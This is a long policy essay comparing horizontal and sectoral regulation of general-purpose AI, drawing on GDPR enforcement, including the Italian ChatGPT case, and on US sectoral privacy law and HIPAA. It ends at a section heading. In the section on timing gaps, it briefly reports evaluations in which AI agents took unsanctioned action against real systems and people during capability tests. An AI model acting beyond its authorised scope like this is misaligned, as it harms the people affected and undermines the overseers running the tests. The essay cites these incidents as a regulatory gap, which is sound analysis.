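# Horizontal and sectoral regulation of advanced AI, judged by data protection, chemicals and medical products

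## What horizontal and sectoral regulation are, and how their records can be compared

Horizontal regulation sets rules for a thing, whatever field people use it in. Sectoral regulation governs one field, such as banking or health, and reaches a technology only when someone uses it there. A butcher's refrigerator falls under both. An electrical-safety standard for refrigerators is horizontal because it applies in a family kitchen, a butcher's shop and a pharmacy. A hygiene rule on how cold a butcher must keep meat is sectoral because it applies only to butchers, and so affects only their refrigerators.

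Governments have regulated personal data, chemicals and medical products for decades, using both horizontal and sectoral regulation. They now face the same choice for artificial intelligence. The choice is hardest for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, because a single model can do many tasks and be used in many fields at once.

A rule's subject determines whether it is horizontal or sectoral, regardless of who issues it. A bank supervisor's rule about all AI systems, for example, would be horizontal. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a catalogue of AI rules from places that host no leading AI developer. The two binding provisions they found in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial free zone, are in its 2023 data protection regulations,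 which they class as horizontal.

A general law can also depend on sector regulators for its enforcement. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI across nearly all fields. While the Act was still a draft, Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) warned that the individual regulators enforcing it might read it differently or lack the capacity to apply it. The law would then lose much of its uniformity, which is one reason to have a single law. Regulators can also act on AI without a special AI rule. In 2023 four American agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, jointly committed to enforcing fairness and discrimination law where companies use automated systems (Park, *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, 2024).

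Park also traces the other names for the two structures. "Horizontal" comes from the explanatory memorandum to the AI Act and "context-specific" from British policy papers, while Israel's government wrote of "lateral" and "modular" approaches. Privacy lawyers speak of "omnibus" and "sectoral" laws, and the Carnegie Endowment calls the alternative to horizontal regulation "vertical". These terms overlap but don't match exactly. The British government stated in 2023 that it would not assign rules to entire sectors and would look instead at outcomes in particular applications, which are narrower than sectors. The Carnegie Endowment also counts a regulation as vertical if it targets one type of AI, so it includes China's rules on deepfake technology. Schwab and colleagues would probably call a rule that covered deepfakes across fields horizontal.

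Most real regimes combine horizontal and sectoral regulation. The AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers and sets general requirements, which standards bodies, courts and national regulators then interpret for particular settings. China has separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, but both require developers to file details of their algorithms in the same registry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions and finds that Britain relies on existing sector regulators, South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, and Japan and Singapore make extensive use of guidance. The eight were chosen to be varied, so the comparison cannot show how common each arrangement is.

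Of the 101 legal and policy documents that Schwab and colleagues catalogued, 25 govern a single sector, and these contain about a quarter of all the provisions. All 25 come from ten of the twenty jurisdictions. The count is rough and leaves out older sector laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, so it probably understates how mixed the regimes are.

### One model under many products

Earlier AI systems mostly did one job. A bank that wanted to predict loan defaults trained a model on past loans and their outcomes, and everyone involved knew what the model was for. General-purpose models are trained differently, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, using language models as their example. The developer hides words in a very large body of text and trains the model to fill in the blanks. The model learns an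 internal representation of words and their relations, which supports a wide range of tasks it was not specifically trained for.

Other companies then adapt the finished model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or just write instructions for it. The same model can end up screening job applicants, writing children's stories, drafting legal documents and helping programmers. Each use raises different concerns. A hiring tool may discriminate, a story may be unsuitable for a child, a legal assistant may invent facts or expose a client's secrets, and a coding assistant may introduce security holes.

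The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its versatility. Such a model "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and a 2025 California law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

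Regulators can therefore intervene at two levels. The model layer consists of the model and the company that developed it. The application layer consists of the products that companies build on the model and the organisations that use them. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. If a hospital buys a note-taking tool, the hospital is the deployer, the seller is the tool's provider, and the company that trained the underlying model is the model's provider.

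In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) treat this variety of functions as a more severe form of the heterogeneity that already made AI a problem for regulators. Much of the difficulty is that neither layer holds all the information a regulator needs. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Yet those capabilities may not be visible from any single application. For example, a bank supervisor examining a customer-service chatbot has little reason to check whether the underlying model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

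Discrimination in hiring, by contrast, depends heavily on how a vendor adapted the model and what the employer does with the results, and the original developer may be unable to foresee either. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The features that all uses share are mostly technical, such as model size and training compute, and are poor guides to most harms. Wang and colleagues still accept such rules where a risk is severe and plausible, rules on use are impractical, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They also would not excuse developers from responsibility, because a few companies control the components that everyone downstream depends on.

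Product liability law shows how awkward the boundary between the layers can be. American courts generally hold the supplier of a component liable only if the component was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. This rule suits a brake pad, which stays the same inside the finished car, better than it suits a model, which fine-tuning changes. To divide responsibility, a court would have to reconstruct who altered the model, what they altered, and how each alteration contributed to the harm.

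### Yardsticks and gaps

A regime can be judged by seven criteria, whatever its structure. Coverage is the range of risks, and of companies responsible for them, that fall within some regulator's mandate. The burden of proof determines whether the firm must show that its product is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. This burden is heaviest for firms under approval before sale, where no one may sell a product until a regulator has assessed the required tests and approved it.

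Timing means when in a product's life duties begin and end, and it depends partly on what a rule targets. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Of the 127 prohibitions in Schwab and colleagues' catalogue, 90 concerned a use of AI and 24 a capability.

Both structures need expertise and staff. A horizontal regime lets a government concentrate scarce specialists on themes that recur across fields, such as transparency and robustness. Sector regulators know their own industries, but the Carnegie Endowment expects businesses to outmatch them if the regulators are given new AI duties without money and technical help.

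Enforcement depends on a rule's details as much as on its penalties. Schwab and colleagues break a duty to report serious incidents into four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any part is missing. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 stated no consequence.

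Both structures can raise firms' costs. Separate rules for separate uses may form a patchwork that is expensive to follow. A general law may impose requirements that make little sense for a given product. Park's example is an elevator that must meet fairness and transparency rules merely because it contains AI.

The last yardstick is how quickly the rules can adapt. A horizontal law needs a legislature that can amend it as the technology changes, especially if it contains fixed technical thresholds. Wang and colleagues note that developers have already reached leading capabilities with much less computing power, which undermines any threshold based on computing power. Sectoral rules can change one at a time, but somebody has to notice each new use and write a rule for it.

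Failures on these yardsticks leave gaps, including coverage gaps, which are risks that fall within no regulator's mandate. Coverage gaps can arise when governments reuse rules written for other purposes. Several governments route reports of AI incidents through channels they built for data breaches, cyber-attacks or financial crime, so even a severe AI failure may trigger no report if it involves no leaked data, service outage or suspicious transaction. Schwab and colleagues also found that none of the twenty jurisdictions had a body responsible for combining reports from different companies, so no body would be responsible for identifying a fault that became visible only across several models.

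A risk that many regulators could address can be neglected much as if it had none. *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (Buzbee, 2003) argues that this can happen when many agencies could each act on part of a problem and none has primacy. People who want action do not know which agency to approach, so their demands are spread across many and each agency feels only a little pressure. An agency is unlikely to be blamed for doing nothing, and if it does act, the others may undo its work. The risk can therefore go unaddressed for years, until a crisis brings sudden and sometimes strict rules.

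A timing gap is a risk that arises before or after the law's duties apply. The AI Act's definition, which Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, reproduces, leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A duty based on this definition alone would start only at market release, and harm can come earlier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

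A capacity gap exists when a regulator has the authority to address a risk but lacks the staff, expertise or information to do so. Such gaps are easy to miss because a list of laws and mandates will show the risk as covered. About four in five of the public bodies in Schwab and colleagues' catalogue had mandates older than general-purpose AI. This is a reason to check their skills and budgets, though it does not prove that they are unfit for the work. Almost every body in the catalogue that governments set up to evaluate models has the opposite problem, because it lacks the power to act on its findings.

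### The limits of precedent

Comparisons between regimes have to generalise from few cases, a basic weakness that Lijphart (1971) described for political science in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*. With only three fields and a handful of major laws, there are more possible explanations of success or failure than cases for telling them apart.

Differences in regulatory records might reflect legal culture rather than regulatory structure. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found that neither side was consistently more precautionary. They considered explanations including political systems, risk perceptions, trade protectionism and legal systems, but none fully accounted for the pattern. Differences depended more on the particular risk than on broad features of the two regimes. This is evidence against attributing a European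 success or an American failure to regulatory structure alone.

Structure also seldom changes by itself. A legislature that replaces several sector laws with one general law may raise the fines, shift the burden of proof and fund a new agency in the same bill. If harm then falls, the cause may be the single law, the fines or the budget. Similarly, a sector regulator may outperform a general one because it has more inspectors. Lijphart recommended choosing cases that are alike in most respects and concentrating on the key variables. Comparing one country before and after a reform partly does this. So does comparing two sets of rules within the European Union, which holds much of the legal system constant. Neither comparison fully separates the effect of structure from the effects of funding and strictness.

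The comparison also depends on whether AI resembles its precedents closely enough. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Critics of such work object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that several uses of an analogy do not need a close resemblance. For example, it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Copying an institution outright requires a much closer match, so her defence supports this use less.

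Choosing a precedent can also mean assuming part of the answer. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) considers nuclear-style international governance suitable if AI poses serious and broad risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that governments can monitor. He considers the internet a better precedent if the risks are minimal, and genetic engineering if AI is both accessible and very risky. People who disagree about the dangers of AI will therefore disagree about which precedent is relevant.

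Personal data allows the most direct comparison of the two structures, because every sector handles it and the European Union governs it with one general law, the GDPR, while the United States has relied largely on separate laws for separate sectors. The supply chain for chemicals resembles that for AI models, since one manufacturer makes a substance that many other firms put into products. The main American and European chemicals laws, TSCA and REACH, have divided the burden of proof differently. Medicines and medical devices show what approval before sale requires of companies and of an expert sector regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

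## The European Union's single law on personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles information about people in the European Union. A hospital, a hairdresser with a booking app and an AI developer must all follow the same law. The main exceptions are household use, such as a family address book, and police and security work, where other rules apply.

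### From legal basis to fine

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name counts, and so does a customer number or a phone's location history if someone could reasonably link it to an individual. The law exempts data as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to make that link. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The law also covers a company outside Europe if it offers goods or services, even free of charge, to people in the Union.

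A controller needs a legal basis before it collects or uses personal data. The GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the controller's "legitimate interests". AI developers rely heavily on legitimate interests because they cannot ask for consent from everyone whose words appear on the internet. Using data about health, religion or other sensitive subjects requires an additional justification.

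People can ask a controller for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. They can also object to some uses, have data erased in some circumstances, or take it to a competitor. Turki noted in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that these rights have uses beyond privacy, as Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

The controller must write an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the planned use, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, the controller must consult the authority before starting. Otherwise it can go ahead on its own judgement. The GDPR therefore places much of the burden of proof on companies, which must be able to demonstrate that they comply, but it has no general requirement for approval before sale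 like the one for medicines.

Each member state has an independent data protection authority (Germany has several) that investigates complaints and can order changes, ban a use of data or impose a fine. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Controllers must report most data breaches to the authority within 72 hours. People can sue for compensation, although Ireland's Supreme Court has said that those who suffer only distress should expect "very, very modest" awards.

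Cross-border cases go to a lead authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. Lawyers call this system the one-stop shop. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for all four. A company with no establishment in Europe has no lead authority, and any national authority may act against it.

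### The enforcement record

Authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which includes Britain. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion of this, including eight of the ten largest fines. The largest was €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection from government surveillance. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising, and Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers to China. In September 2026 Ireland fined Google €403 million over location data and gave it six months to comply, as Stanciuc reported in *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data* (2026).

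Companies may never pay much of this money. The fines on Meta, Amazon and TikTok add up to about €2.5 billion, over a third of the January total. A court has annulled Amazon's fine, Meta was still appealing in mid-2026, and RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reported that TikTok was appealing too. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* puts the annulled and contested share of all fines at nearly 40%. It also cites an estimate by noyb, a privacy group that brings many complaints, that large technology firms had paid only 0.6% of their fines in Ireland. Much of the unpaid money is still being contested in court, so the estimate partly reflects how long appeals take.

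In the Amazon case, the regulator's order changed the company's conduct, but no fine had been collected nearly five years after the original decision. In March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court agreed that Amazon had lacked a valid legal basis for its advertising and had informed users badly. But it annulled the fine because the EU's top court had, since the original decision, required authorities to consider whether a company was at fault, for example through negligence. The regulator now has to reassess the penalty. Amazon had already obeyed the order to change its practices, as the regulator, CNPD (2026), pointed out.

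Authorities seldom impose fines. PPC Land reports that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. Many cases need only a correction, so a low rate is not necessarily a failure, but delay is harder to defend. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority, which had refused to investigate a complaint about Meta made on the day the GDPR took effect. In a case about WhatsApp, other national authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision, and the EDPB made the Irish authority raise the fine substantially.

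Part of the delay comes from national procedures. The GDPR gave Europe one set of duties but left each country its own administrative rules, and these differences slowed joint investigations, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Workload also strains the authorities, which DLA Piper describes as inundated. Organisations reported an average of 443 data breaches a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% on the year before. The authorities appear to lack capacity, though the number of notifications is not enough to determine how many more investigators they need.

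A second regulation, adopted in November 2025, harmonises how authorities handle cross-border complaints and will apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025). *Enhancing GDPR Enforcement* (Pasek, 2025), which describes the text shortly before its adoption, gives a limit of 12 months for simple investigations and 15 months for others, with up to 12 more for complex cases. PPC Land had warned that an earlier draft would create about ten types of procedure and cause more delay.

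### Costs, competition and privacy

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. They then modelled users' demand for apps and developers' decisions to launch them, to compare the long-run market with and without the GDPR. In the model, consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) was about a third lower with the GDPR.

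Users would have wanted some of the missing apps. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. Nobody knows in advance which apps will become popular, so if half as many developers try, users lose some popular apps as well as the failures.

How much of this decline the GDPR caused is less certain. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) argues that the fall in app numbers doesn't match the law's start date exactly, and that app stores earn most of their revenue outside the EU, so it would be surprising if a European law made a third of the world's apps disappear. Developers elsewhere may have withdrawn apps to avoid European liability, but the EU's small share of revenue makes that a weak explanation for so large an effect. The decline is well documented,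 but attributing all of it to the GDPR would require data on what else Google changed in its store at the time.

Effects on established firms look smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Demirer and co-authors' finding that firms stored 26% less data after the GDPR. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The review also cites Frey and Presidente's estimate of a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits. Its firmest conclusion is that the costs burdened small firms most, and that large firms gained from the market concentration that followed.

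*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) lists greater market concentration among the law's unintended results. Websites pass visitors' data to outside vendors that supply advertising, analytics and other services. The review cites work by Johnson and co-authors, which found that 27,000 leading websites cut their use of such vendors in Europe by 15% after the GDPR. Concentration plausibly rose because a website that has to justify each vendor has an incentive to keep a few large ones.

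Some of these drawbacks also benefit privacy. A site with fewer vendors exposes its visitors to fewer companies, and a firm cannot leak data it never stored. According to the NBER summary, apps also became less intrusive. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in third-party tracking across apps on the British Play Store. Both findings can be true, since third-party tracking is only one form of intrusion. The British study also found slightly fewer trackers from companies based in Germany and the Netherlands, which supports the suspicion that the law gave global firms an advantage over European ones.

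Researchers have measured the GDPR's harms much more thoroughly than its benefits. The 2023 review found that studies of the law's wider impact mainly measure economic and competitive effects, rather than whether it achieved its aims. Researchers can easily count apps, but nobody has a comparable count of the identity thefts, exposures of medical records or manipulative advertisements that the law prevented. The existing studies therefore cannot show whether the GDPR's benefits outweigh its harms.

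### The Italian case against ChatGPT

Italy used the GDPR against a general-purpose model four months after the model's public launch. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected, among other things, to how little OpenAI told people about its use of their data. The Garante didn't need a new AI law to act, because ChatGPT processed personal data and the GDPR therefore already covered it.

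On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the ban. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), they included a legal basis for the processing and age checks to keep out children under 13. OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks. The service returned on 28 April, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

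The penalty took until November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training before training began, had not reported the March breach to the Garante, had explained its processing poorly and had lacked age checks at launch. It also penalised OpenAI for failing to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. The fine was large by GDPR standards, ranking 38th of 3,051 in Enforcement Tracker, a public database.

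By then OpenAI had a European establishment. It had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante sent Ireland the parts of the case that concerned continuing conduct and kept the breaches it considered complete. OpenAI argued that the Garante should have sent the entire case.

A Rome court agreed in March 2026 and annulled both the fine and the information campaign. The judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) relies on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a company that sets up in Europe during an investigation benefits from the one-stop shop. The case must then move to the new lead authority, provided no final decision has been taken. The court found no legal basis for treating completed breaches differently. Other countries' authorities had already sent their own OpenAI files to Dublin.

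The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, and lawyers disagree about what happens next. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga, two legal scholars, are less confident. They call the court's reasoning unpersuasive in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), and PPC Land's account of their analysis identifies a possible gap in enforcement. The 72-hour deadline for reporting the March breach passed before OpenAI Ireland existed. Italy has lost the case, and the judgment does not establish that Ireland can punish conduct from before the company arrived there. If it cannot, a foreign developer could launch across Europe, wait for investigations to open and then choose its regulator. A single judge of a first-instance court gave the ruling, so a higher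 court may still decide otherwise.

No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), although authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany had opened investigations. The same article reports that negotiation and urgent action brought quicker results. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical safeguards. Ireland went to court in August 2024 to stop X from using European users' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X gave up the practice permanently. Such settlements can change products within weeks or months, but they leave other developers without a ruling on what the law requires.

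Italy has continued to fine AI companies. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. According to Radiocor's *AI* (2026), the faults included weak protection of minors, a late impact assessment and delay in appointing an EU representative. Only companies without a European establishment have to appoint one, which probably explains why Italy did not have to defer to a lead authority.

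### What the law reaches in a model

In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position on AI models. The EDPB's answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), is soft law that guides national authorities when they investigate developers or deployers.

Much depends on whether a trained model still contains personal data. A model does not store its training texts as documents, but users can sometimes get it to reproduce parts of them. The EDPB decided that authorities must judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about individuals, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must supply supporting documentation, including evidence of how well the model resists attempts at extraction.

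A developer may rely on legitimate interests if it passes a three-step test. First, its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and building a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would do. Third, the rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. To judge this, the authorities consider what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data is online. Safeguards beyond the legal minimum can tip the balance in the developer's favour. Authorities can apply the test to very different facts, but a developer cannot be sure of the outcome until an authority has examined its case.

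The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model retains personal data and another company deploys it, authorities should ask whether the deployer appropriately checked how the developer trained it. The GDPR therefore applies to both the model layer and the application layer. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the original breach should not affect the lawfulness of later use, although authorities can still punish the unlawful training.

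The GDPR applies from the moment a developer collects personal data, so it covers part of the period before release that a law tied to market release would miss. It also covers some harms from a model's answers. People have used the GDPR's accuracy requirement to complain in Poland and Austria about false statements that ChatGPT made about individuals. Such errors are harder to correct in a model than in a customer database, since there may be no single entry to change. There are no final decisions in these cases, so the accuracy requirement remains largely untested for AI.

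The GDPR mostly does not cover dangerous capabilities. If a developer trained a model on chemistry papers and computer code after removing all personal data, the GDPR would not require the developer to test whether the model might help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network. Even when a model does contain personal data, the impact assessment concerns the risks of processing that data. An authority that banned the processing might take a dangerous model off the market, but only by coincidence. The GDPR is a horizontal law that applies to every sector, but it has a coverage gap for risks that do not arise from personal data.

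### The amendments and the burden on small firms

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also covers cookies, other data rules and the AI Act. The Commission estimates that the package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Companies would have to report only breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They would use one portal for reports that they now send to several regulators. The Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data and to make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for AI training.

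Member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. They would keep the existing definition of personal data but make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text, so the GDPR's current rules continue to apply.

The compromise has critics on both sides. noyb (2026) says it creates "massive loopholes for AI". The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplification. Turki reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

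The amendments respond to a long-running complaint that the GDPR burdens small firms too heavily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes uniform duties as regressive, because complying takes up a larger share of a small firm's resources. It prefers the approach of India's data protection law, which reserves the heaviest duties for the largest users of data. The GDPR makes some allowances for size, such as lighter record-keeping for many firms with fewer than 250 employees, but its main duties apply regardless of size.

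Defenders of the law reply that its weakness is enforcement. Berjon, a technologist, argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. The record gives defenders some support. Amazon contested its fine for nearly five years, OpenAI's fine was annulled without a ruling on its conduct, and tracking in British apps barely changed.

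Both complaints can be true, and they call for different remedies. A small firm pays for legal advice and paperwork even if no inspector ever visits, so faster investigations would do little for it. Lighter duties for small firms would not speed up a case in Dublin against a large company that can afford years of litigation. Neither problem follows directly from having one law for all sectors. A single law can set heavier duties for larger companies, as India's does, and much of the delay comes from dividing cases among national authorities with different procedures. The 2025 regulation improves the procedure, but whether that is enough cannot be judged until after it starts to apply in April 2027. An investigation that began then and took the full 15 months would end in July 2028.

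## Privacy law by sector in the United States

Congress has passed privacy laws for one kind of record at a time, rather than a general law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers some of what those laws leave out by acting against dishonest business practices across most of the economy.

### A law for each kind of record

Congress considered a general privacy law in 1974, when Senator Samuel Ervin introduced a bill to cover federal agencies, state and local governments, and any other organisation that kept personal information in an information system. *Preemption and Privacy* (Schwartz, 2009) compares the bill to a modern European data protection law. Legislators doubted that private companies posed much of a threat outside credit reporting, which Congress had already regulated. They also doubted that one policy could suit so many kinds of organisation. They limited the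 bill to federal agencies, and it became the Privacy Act of 1974.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets credit bureaus supply reports only for certain purposes, such as decisions on loans, insurance or jobs, and lets people dispute errors. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988 after a newspaper published the video rental records of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) was mainly about insurance, but it led to national rules on medical privacy, which most health organisations had to follow from April 2003. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, websites and online services need a parent's permission to collect data from children under 13. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks to explain how they share customers' information and to let customers refuse some sharing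 with outside companies.

Most companies preferred this arrangement. A few proposed a general law around 2000, but most opposed the idea, as the privacy scholar Daniel Solove recalled in a post that Dissent (2019) republished as *Will the United States Finally Enact a Federal Comprehensive Privacy Law?*

The FTC's power comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, so a company that breaks its own privacy policy risks an FTC case. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence unless it also broke a more specific rule. The FTC also has no authority over banks or most non-profits.

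### One diagnosis in four places

When a hospital diagnoses a patient with depression, HIPAA protects the hospital's record of the diagnosis because the hospital is a "covered entity". So are health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and other providers that send health information electronically for purposes such as billing. The hospital may use the diagnosis to treat the patient and collect payment, but it generally needs the patient's written permission to sell it. It must also keep the record secure and tell the patient about a breach. Largely the same duties apply to "business associates", the contractors and subcontractors that handle the diagnosis for the hospital.

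HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the record. A therapist who never bills electronically may fall outside it. HIPAA also doesn't cover records that an employer keeps about its own staff, even if the employer is a hospital. If a patient asks a hospital to send her record to an app of her choice, HIPAA stops applying to the app's copy.

If a patient enters her diagnosis in a fitness app, HIPAA doesn't apply unless the developer works on behalf of a hospital or insurer. The FTC can act if the developer breaks its promises or treats her unfairly, but a developer that discloses its data sharing in a privacy policy is much harder to accuse of deception, even if few users read the policy. The FTC's 2009 Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health app developers to tell users about a breach, including when the developer itself disclosed their data without permission. Neither the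 FTC's general powers nor this rule gives the patient anything like HIPAA's full set of rights.

A data broker, which collects and sells information about people it usually has no dealings with, may then buy the diagnosis. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies if the broker supplies it for a decision about a loan, a job or insurance, but generally not if the broker sells advertisers a list of people with depression. A 2024 federal law stops brokers from selling sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies those countries control, but it does not restrict most domestic sales.

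HIPAA covers some uses of an AI chatbot but not others. If a hospital buys a chatbot to summarise patients' notes, the supplier is a business associate and HIPAA applies. If a patient types the same diagnosis into a consumer chatbot at home, HIPAA does not apply, even if the model is the same. She then depends on the company's promises, the FTC and state law. The FTC's breach rule may not cover a general-purpose chatbot, because it applies to personal health records and not to every service that receives health information.

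The GDPR would treat a patient's diagnosis as sensitive data whether a hospital or an app held it. Under US federal law, a patient who copies her diagnosis from a hospital's website into an app can lose most of the legal protection for that copy.

### HIPAA's enforcement record

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA mainly by asking organisations to correct their practices. California Healthline's *HHS Relying Upon Voluntary Compliance To Enforce HIPAA* reported that the department had received more than 19,000 complaints in the early years and imposed no civil fines. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that the number of complaints had passed 41,000 by 2009 and that some people were complaining of weak enforcement.

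Fines and settlements have since become more common but are still rare. Between April 2003 and October 2024, HHS received 374,321 complaints and obtained payments worth $144.9 million in 152 cases, according to its *Enforcement Highlights*. HHS closed about 69% of its completed cases as ineligible. Some of those complaints concerned organisations outside HIPAA, but others were late or described lawful conduct, so the figure does not measure HIPAA's coverage gap.

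HHS resolved 28,228 complaints in 2024, about 95% of them without an investigation, either because the complaint was ineligible or because HHS gave the organisation advice instead. It completed 1,370 investigations and required corrective action in 663 of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. Only 22 cases that year, including some that did not begin with a complaint, ended in a payment, for a total of $9.9 million.

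The lack of inspections is a clearer problem with HIPAA than the low rate of fines. As with the GDPR, few fines do not prove that the law has failed. Audits can find a weakness before anyone exploits it. The law requires HHS to audit health organisations periodically, but HHS began no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money.

In 2024, criminals hacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims. The breach affected an estimated 192 million people, more than half the country's population, according to HIPAA Journal. HIPAA covered the company throughout, so legal coverage alone did not prevent the breach, though the case does not show that an audit would have.

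HHS has since concentrated on organisations that fail to assess their security risks properly. It announced 16 settlements with such organisations between January and August 2025, then none for six months, according to McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*. One of the first settlements announced after that gap involved a software company, so HIPAA can reach technology suppliers to health organisations. Four more settlements in April 2026 totalled just over $1.1 million, and HHS will monitor each organisation for two years (Physicians Practice, 2026).

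### Health data outside HIPAA

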